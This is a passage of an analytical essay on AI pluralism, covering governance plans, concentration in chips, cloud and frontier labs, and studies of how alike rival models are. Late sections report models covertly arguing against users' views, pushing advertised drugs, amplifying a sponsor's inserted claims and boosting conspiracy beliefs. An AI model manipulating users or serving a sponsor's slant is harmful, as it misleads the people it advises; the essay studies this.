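The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting limits on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but could not make one without at least five partners. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a kill switch for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, which could be decrypted only if six of them agreed.

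These checks are harder to withdraw than a rule because a partner with a kill switch can use it without persuading a court or a legislature. They are not foolproof, since a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the building might copy it then unless the chips prevent it. MacAskill himself still counts concentration of power among his main reasons for hesitating between this plan and well-regulated private companies.

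Partners would also share the cost. At the peak of the Apollo programme, NASA's budget was about 0.8 per cent of US national income, equivalent to roughly $244 billion a year today, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, more than four years of spending at that rate.

Bostrom's later proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would spread ownership instead. People and governments around the world could buy shares in a company called AGI Corp, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one foreign country. Governments would help it stay ahead, for example by restricting its competitors' access to chips, and it could buy those competitors. But a few people can keep control of a company that many people own, as Anthropic's founders show.

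Not every multinational plan would reduce the number of projects. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", capable countries other than the United States and China, to build frontier models. The partnership would protect its members' independence by adding another competitor.

### Many projects under common rules

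Forethought thinks that how well a single project or a group of projects is set up matters more than the number of projects. For example, several companies could keep developing AI if each needed a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

Such rules need an authority that can enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one proposed American framework and finds that its testing requirement would be effective only if the government's AI testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The framework would make developers liable for severe harm, but nobody has yet turned that principle into a standard a court could apply.

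National rules do not address the race with China. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for the US and China to regulate AI together. It recommends "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI slowly, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but in data centres that both governments could inspect. Everyone would face the same limit on how capable models could be, and the two countries would raise it together.

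The plan depends first on finding the chips. Only a few companies design or manufacture them, and the largest data centres are too big to hide, so the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of the chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need about 66 days to do the computing that the rest could do in one. The group estimates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The technology for monitoring what happens inside the data centres does not exist yet, though Alexander expects it would take only one or two years to prepare.

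The deal would also have to achieve its purpose before it broke down. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to track. He therefore wants the two countries to use the time the deal gives them within a decade or two. They would pause AI development when AIs match the best human experts and have those AIs work on safety.

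The *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends that companies make almost all their algorithms, experiments and training runs public at once, mainly to help governments and companies make better decisions, but also because secrecy makes it easier for them to abuse their power. Alexander opposed openness in 2015 because Dr. Amoral could download the plans and run them. Under Plan A he could still download them, but he would have no unmonitored data centre large enough to run them. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* notes that full openness would also cause the United States to lose part of its lead, and treats independent auditing as a fallback if full openness proves unacceptable.

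Plan A would keep many companies and give everyone access to their models, but the same limit would apply to all of them. If the US and Chinese governments agreed on a restriction, no company could offer a way around it. This resembles Corvia, where five varied companies depended on one licence. A single limit may be justified despite this drawback when it blocks help with biological weapons, but much less so when it restricts political advice.

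The two governments would also disagree. In one of the plan's examples, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AIs learn on the job, and people around the world argue about whether the company may continue. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does.

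## How concentrated AI development is

Neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted anything like Plan A, so for now the market largely decides how many strong AI developers there are. The hope that rival AIs will check one another depends on having several developers of roughly equal strength. How many there are depends on which stage of development is counted, because a frontier model needs chips, data centres, money for training and customers, and the leading companies differ from stage to stage.

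### An index of concentration

Ardenia, Belmar and Corvia had the same score on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. For example, if five companies have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,750. A monopoly scores 10,000, and *n* equal companies score 10,000 divided by *n*, so this market is as concentrated as one with about 3.6 equal companies (10,000 ÷ 2,750).

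Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, officials presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by at least 100 points, to above 1,800. The think tank ICLE objects that such measures predict harm poorly, partly because companies with lower costs or better products gain market share by serving customers well. That objection is fair when the concern is high prices, but the hope that rival AIs would preserve pluralism depends on their being nearly equal, which the index measures.

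Concentration is higher if the companies share a supplier. Suppose the companies with 40, 20 and 10 per cent of the market all rent their computing from one cloud company. Counting them as one company with 70 per cent raises the index to 5,550, equivalent to about 1.8 equal-sized companies. That overstates the problem in normal times, since a cloud company doesn't set its customers' prices or write their models' answers. It is about right in an emergency, when the cloud company could shut off all three.

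### Chips and data centres

Chips are the most concentrated stage. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for running AI agents, and the latest version of Google's own chip, the TPU, about 14 per cent (reported by iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Even without Nvidia's older chips, these shares give a concentration index above 5,500, equivalent to a market split evenly among fewer than two companies. Blackwell has only 50 per cent of the world's peak arithmetic speed, but agents also need a lot of fast memory, which Blackwell has.

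There is even less choice further back in the supply chain. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article from the first years after ChatGPT, found that Samsung was the only other company making similarly small and powerful chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplied the machines that print the smallest ones.

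The cloud market looks much less concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with 26 per cent going to Amazon, 19 per cent to Microsoft and 16 per cent to Google. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives shares for smaller sellers, including 4 per cent each for Oracle and Alibaba. Together these figures put the index between about 1,340 and 1,440, equivalent to a market of about seven equal-sized companies and well below the 1,800 threshold in the merger guidelines.

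However, AI accounts for only about a third of this spending, and the sellers are less independent than they look. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. Anthropic's 2 per cent share is counted separately, even though Anthropic rents most of its machines from other companies on the list.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than cloud sales. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google has bought around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that runs on its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Subtracting Meta's share of about a tenth leaves Amazon, Microsoft and Google with about 60 per cent at most, somewhat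 less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs report.

### The five largest users of computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so comparing developers requires estimating how much computing power each one uses, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Computing power used (million H100s) | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
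|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The index for these five is about 2,220, the same as it would be for 4.5 companies of equal size. This is the best evidence that several near-equal rivals exist, though the ranges are so wide that DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. The figures include computing used to serve customers as well as for research and training. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving customers and research and training.

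The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and the software that picks advertisements and videos. That leaves room for newcomers, but the two leading start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, may take up that share. They had 15 to 20 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. In a deliberately simple illustration by Epoch AI, they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's supply triples. Their share would reach about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

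They probably could not keep this up, because their growth would soon be limited by how fast the world can make chips. But the pattern has started to appear. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold. The two leaders are becoming more equal and may be pulling ahead of the other developers.

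### Models, revenue and users

In October 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on popular benchmarks, according to *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. By May 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) named only three dominant builders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both counts can be right because a fixed standard gets easier to meet every year, while only a few companies stay near the top. A residents' association that needs help with a planning file benefits from the many companies that can beat GPT-4, but a bank trying to keep out hackers who have the latest model needs one of the few at the top.

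Revenue is harder to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A widely quoted September figure for OpenAI was $70 billion, but Axios later explained that it included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's accounts do. Counting this way can add $20 billion, which could easily change which company appears larger.

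At least two companies have similar numbers of users. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Google's Gemini app has also reached a billion users, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). A concentration index would mean little here because many people use both, which also makes switching easy.

### Rivals with a stake in one another

Amazon and Google each own about a seventh of Anthropic, and both sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back as cloud revenue. Sharma (2026) adds in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that they can report a rise in the value of their stakes as profit. Anthropic's rising value added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains.

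Such ties weaken competition. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for an AI service that takes computing worth $50 in rent. Providing that computing costs Google $32, in line with the margin of about 36 per cent that its cloud business earned in the third quarter of 2026. If the customer chooses Gemini, Google makes $68. If the customer chooses Claude, and Anthropic rents the computing from Google, Google makes $18 on the rent, and its 13.7 per cent stake entitles it to about $7 of Anthropic's $50 profit. Google would still rather win the customer, but losing costs it $43 instead of the $68 it would lose without these ties.

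The stake also weakens Google's motive to expose a rival's faults, and much of the hope for rival AIs depends on such motives. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading, and a scandal that cut that value by a tenth would cost Google about $27 billion on paper. Neither Amazon nor Google can vote its shares, so they have little formal control over Anthropic, but owning them still gives both companies a financial reason to keep quiet about its faults.

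Sharma wants regulators to make the companies unwind these holdings. This would be hard in practice because Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power, and only a few companies can supply it on credit or in exchange for shares.

SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic but is not a large shareholder. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Moving 300,000 H100s from SpaceX to Anthropic in the table above would raise the index from 2,220 to about 2,360. SpaceX is still competing, and plans to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100s. But a developer that falls behind may earn more by renting its machines to a rival than by competing with it.

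### What could reduce the number of developers

Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion. Let *F* be a developer's yearly cost of building its models, *M* the number of customers in the market, *p* the yearly price and *c* the cost of serving one customer. If the developers share the customers equally, the largest number that can cover their costs is:

(*p* − *c*) × *M* / *F*

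In an invented example, each developer has a fixed cost *F* of $10 billion a year and spends $50 to serve each customer, and the market has 200 million customers who each pay $250. The market can support four developers at that price, and if a fifth entered, each would lose $2 billion a year. A single developer could cover its costs by charging $100, while five would have to charge $300. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can, and *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that machine learning has the characteristics of one.

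The fixed cost has been rising fast. The computing that goes into frontier models grew about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, according to INET. Cheaper chips offset only part of this. If *F* rose to $40 billion in the example while the number of customers doubled, only two developers could cover their costs. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* contrasts these costs with the early internet, when students could start Facebook in a college dorm.

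Size brings other advantages. One model can do copyediting, coding and medical work, so a large developer spreads its costs over more products. More users also produce more data for improving the model, and a better model attracts more users. The largest effect may come from AI that speeds up its developer's research, which could let a leading lab pull far ahead, according to INET's article. The formula above assumes equal developers, so it would no longer apply if that happened.

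Competition may also drive companies out. If two companies sell identical products, each can take all the customers by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving customers. In this model, which economists call the Bertrand paradox, the market can't support even one developer. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur think AI models are close to this position because they are largely undifferentiated and customers can switch easily. They compared six earlier industries, including railways, electricity and airlines, and found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept the profits. In the late 1990s, telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and investors lost about $2 trillion.

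Narayanan and Kapur expect AI developers to build business software that customers find hard to leave, which is how enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades. If this strategy works, more developers could survive, but each would have more power over its customers. The strategy also hurts smaller companies that build on the developers' models, so Ramzanali and Wheeler want a rule that stops developers from giving competitors worse prices, speed or service.

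### What could keep the field open

Copying lowers the fixed cost. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. If a follower could build a comparable model for $1 billion a year instead of $10 billion, the market in the example could support 40 of them. But the leaders would then have less reason to pay for the next advance and more reason to keep their best models private.

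OpenAI also cut the price of generating text by 92 per cent between March 2023 and October 2024, and in mid-2026 the leading developers offered discounts of up to 75 per cent, according to Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*. Lower prices let more small organisations use AI and build on it, but it is less clear whether they keep the number of developers up. The article interprets the price war as a bet that the survivors will dominate the market, as happened in internet search and social media.

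In an interview reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the economist Jason Furman doubts that most people will need the best model. He compares the leading developers to makers of ever faster cars. Going 500 miles an hour instead of 100 matters to racing drivers but not to most drivers, and he thinks the best models will likewise matter to people in cybersecurity and some research. If he is right, a company several months behind the leaders can still serve most people.

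### Open-weight models

The most capable open-weight models come mainly from China. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 75 per cent more than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to News Anyway. At one byte per parameter, loading it would take 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university or a city government could run such a model, but a residents' association would have to rent it by the hour, quite possibly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. For this reason, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that open models probably cannot remove the power of chip and cloud companies.

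On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on the market, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Open-weight models are further behind the strongest AI that exists, since developers keep some models for their own use.

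A US rule could lengthen it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

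Suppose each new Kimi model is three months behind the closed models at release, and the closed models improve steadily. With a release every six months, the gap would grow to nine months before each new model arrived and average six. With a release every year, it would grow to 15 months and average nine. Other developers might fill part of the gap, but the strongest candidates are also Chinese and face the same rule. Open-weight models let smaller groups stop relying on the large American developers, so a policy aimed at China would also protect those developers from competition at home.

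Soon after Kimi K3's release, some US officials called for restrictions on access to Chinese models. In an August 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, companies asked policymakers not to restrict open-weight models and to distinguish distillation, which they called "a widely used technique", from unlawful copying of models. News Anyway reports that 32 companies and organisations signed at first, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and that Google signed the next day.

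Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter. It has long argued that more capable models need stronger safeguards, and nobody can add safeguards to a model that people have already downloaded. It also sells closed models, so restrictions on open ones would help its business. The signatories had commercial reasons too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Google rent out computing power for them. OpenAI signed but keeps its own best models closed.

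AI that doesn't try to match the frontier is another source of openness. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives and mapped nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist at all other layers. This shows that alternatives are possible, but not that many people use them.

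Money is a large part of why smaller AI developers struggle to compete. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French open-weight developer Mistral, said in February 2026 that he did not want three or four companies to own and control AI, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). Mistral was worth about €12 billion after its last funding round, while investors then valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion.

### If the boom ends

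Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI bust like those of the railway age could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The railways are a useful precedent. American railways consolidated after the financial panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* (2025). The public still benefited, because the tracks lasted for decades and farmers kept most of what they gained from reaching distant markets. Kshirsagar doubts that the public would benefit from AI in the same way. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than rails, and cloud companies can charge for every use of a model, so they may keep more of the gains.

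Google, Amazon and Microsoft have other businesses to fall back on, while the younger developers mostly have payment commitments. Anthropic disclosed about $657 billion in infrastructure deals when it filed to go public, and it must pay $498 billion of that even if it never uses the computing, according to Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* If Anthropic's revenue collapsed, its most likely buyers would be the companies it owed, two of which already own shares in it.

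If AI developers failed in a bust, anyone could still use their open-weight models, which Kshirsagar suggests might be the equivalent of abandoned railway track. But the models would become outdated, and someone would have to pay for new ones.

### Four possible markets

These forces pull in different directions, and nobody knows which will prevail. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) reduces the uncertainty to how interchangeable AI models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. The answers to these two questions give four possible markets. In the table, the signs to watch for are inferences from the evidence above, and the rest is Gahntz's.

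| Market | Are models interchangeable? | Money needed | Signs that it is coming | Where value would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Training gets cheaper and open-weight models catch up | Applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A great deal | Prices keep falling while training costs keep rising | Infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones | Little | Developers with private data lead in particular fields | Companies with data and expertise in a field |
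| Big AI | No | A great deal | The open-weight gap widens and one or two developers pull ahead | Frontier developers |

At the end of 2026 the evidence fits Brent Crude AI best. Leading models are similar, prices are under pressure, and building a model costs billions. The short open-weight gap points towards Generic AI, but the makers of the best open models also need a lot of computing power, so the gap may not stay short. The chip rule and AI that speeds up its maker's research both push towards Big AI. According to Gahntz, Big AI is the only one of the four scenarios that would justify the present valuations of frontier developers, so investors are in effect betting against a market of many equal rivals.

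Chip and computing suppliers win in all four possible future markets. Even if there were hundreds of models, most would run on a few companies' machines, as in Corvia. Gahntz therefore recommends measures that would help in most of these futures, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers, requiring products to work together and using government purchases to support alternatives.

Specialized Frontiers can look more competitive than it is. Suppose there are ten fields of equal size, from medicine to shipping, and a different company has a monopoly in each. The index for the AI market as a whole would be 1,000, the same as if ten equal rivals competed in every field. But only one company's model could read a hospital's scans, so the hospital couldn't get a second opinion from another company's model.

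## How different the rival AIs are

A hospital benefits from asking a second AI model for its opinion only if that model can be right where the first is wrong. Researchers can test whether rival AIs differ in this way by giving many companies' models the same questions. The models respond to exams, forecasting questions and creative requests more similarly than one would expect given their separate owners. They often differ on contested political questions, partly depending on who made them.

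### The same wrong answers

Two good models agree most of the time because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other (Stanford's Helm) with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they picked the same option 60 per cent of the time on Helm. On the larger leaderboard they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

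Suppose that a share *s* of these joint errors has a common cause that produces the same answer, and that the rest are random picks among the three wrong options. Then *s* + (1 − *s*)/3 = 0.6, so *s* is 0.4, meaning that two in five joint errors would have a common cause. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Students who miss a question also tend to choose the most plausible wrong answer without copying one another. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models look too alike depends on how we expect independent models to behave, and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

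Ownership explained little of the agreement: having the same developer raised it by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This weakens the hope that rivals will check one another, because the models most worth consulting are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

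Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who use AI to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the 20th power). When each employer used a model picked at random from 20, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job. Similarity between models harms applicants whom every model ranks low, but in a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, it helped the successful applicants, who received several offers and could take the job they liked best.

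Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If *N* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model, whose errors have a correlation of about 0.68, are worth 1.4 independent forecasters. Three rival models with a correlation of 0.78 would be worth 1.2, and a hundred would be worth 1.3, so the number of companies would hardly matter. But part of the correlation would arise even between forecasters who reason differently, because two forecasters who always answer "50 per cent" make identical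 errors, and an event that nobody could foresee surprises everyone.

### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 requests with no right answer that people had sent to chatbots, and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. They reported detailed results for 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. Software scored how close each pair of answers was in meaning. Answers to the same request from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in ads for a phone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

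Any two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they will easily look more alike than answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so the effect was smaller but still present.

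The larger gap is that neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but dropped those answers because they suspected chatbots had written most of them.

In tests of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 per cent of the answers about time still included a river. Across 12 topics, telling the model to be a poet with startling images, or to avoid what other models would write, cut the share of the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. Users can therefore get somewhat more variety if they know to ask for it.

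Models from rival companies can share a political slant, which may be harmful. Researchers at Oxford asked models from several companies to improve social media posts on contested topics while keeping their meaning. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, the models tended to push posts in similar directions, towards gun control, legal marijuana and feminism and away from atheism and the death penalty. Models can also make the same mistakes about obscure facts. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 300 writing systems and found that they tended to wrongly attribute the same features to scripts, with an average correlation of 0.91.

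### Why they are alike

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three causes of similarity among the major models. They all learn from much the same public internet. Developers then train them on human ratings, which may reward the same style in every model. They also all use versions of the transformer, the standard neural network design for language. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* emphasises the training on human ratings.

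Models may also learn from one another, through distillation or from the large amount of AI-written text now on the web. The evidence is circumstantial. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models were unusually similar to models outside their own families. This could be because other developers trained on their output, or because the GPT and Qwen models are simply the most typical. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

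The causes matter because they have different remedies. A developer can change how it trains on ratings, and the advocates of many AI constitutions want it to, but it can't easily replace the public internet. Distillation has mixed effects on pluralism, because it lets more companies enter the market but makes their models more alike. A country that relied on it to multiply its AI companies could end up like Belmar, with many companies selling models that give the same answers.

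### The sponsor's mark

Models differ more clearly in politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, from activists to generals, in up to six languages. They used descriptions because models' answers to direct questions about their opinions change with the wording. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable view of the person on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Claude described Edward Snowden, who leaked US surveillance secrets, in terms that it later rated neutral.

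Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders, while American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model, which serves the domestic market.

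The title claims more than the study can prove. Buyl and colleagues did not identify the causes of the models' leanings. The same model could lean differently in different languages, so some of what looks like a sponsor's ideology may come from the texts available in Arabic, Russian or Chinese. The models also date from 2024. Still, models from companies in the same country leaned differently even when answering in the same language, which is hard to explain by language alone. Buyl and colleagues think such variety may be healthy for democracy and want regulators to prevent monopolies or oligopolies instead of demanding neutrality.

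Some slants have a known source. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require output to uphold "core socialist values", and when DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. Two months later, users noticed a new version searching for Elon Musk's posts before answering contested questions. The model had not been instructed to follow Musk's views, but xAI explained that it looked up what the company or Musk had said when asked what it thought.

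The Oxford researchers also recreated a feature of X, Musk's social network, in which Grok explains a post. Grok was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one by one and traced this slant to a sentence telling Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". A sponsor can thus change a model's politics, or change them back, in minutes without retraining it.

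### Politics, refusals and advertising in 2026

One company's chatbot can also give different people different answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states ask ChatGPT the same political questions through their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations on and off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

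A week after the election, the researchers asked 167 people to repeat the test. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5 per cent), usually a Democrat. Before the election, 78 per cent of the answers about whom to vote for had cited the official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but now none did. The questions were now in the past tense, which may explain part of the change. Still, users can't assume that a chatbot will be as cautious after an election as it was before. AI models judged the answers, so they may have missed a slant that they shared with ChatGPT.

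Companies differ more sharply in what their models refuse to do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told frontier models to persuade people of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused, while other models complied and substantially increased people's belief in the theories. The same model can also refuse a request once and comply the next time. While preparing the experiment for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra ten times to argue for a flat tax that would cost poorer people more, and it refused five times. Residents who are refused help with their lawsuit might therefore get it by asking the same model again.

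Rival companies' models also differ in how much advertisements influence them. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Mount Sinai gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic clinical cases and asked which drug to prescribe, with and without an advertisement at the start of the message. Portfolio's *Észrevétlenül terelhetik a reklámok az AI gyógyszerajánlásait* (2026) reports that in 13 prescription cases the advertisement raised the choice of the advertised drug from 35.0 to 47.6 per cent on average. The change was 22 to 35 percentage points for the Google models, 3 to 18 for the OpenAI models, and −4 to 9 for the Anthropic models. In four combinations of model and case, one involving a patient with heart failure, the model never recommended the advertised drug without the advertisement and always recommended it with the advertisement. The researchers did not identify why the companies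 differed. A patient could still avoid most of the effect by choosing another company's model, provided they knew that advertisements were influencing the first.

### How much a slant moves people

A sponsor's slant matters less if it doesn't change users' views. The best test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment that randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single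 open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

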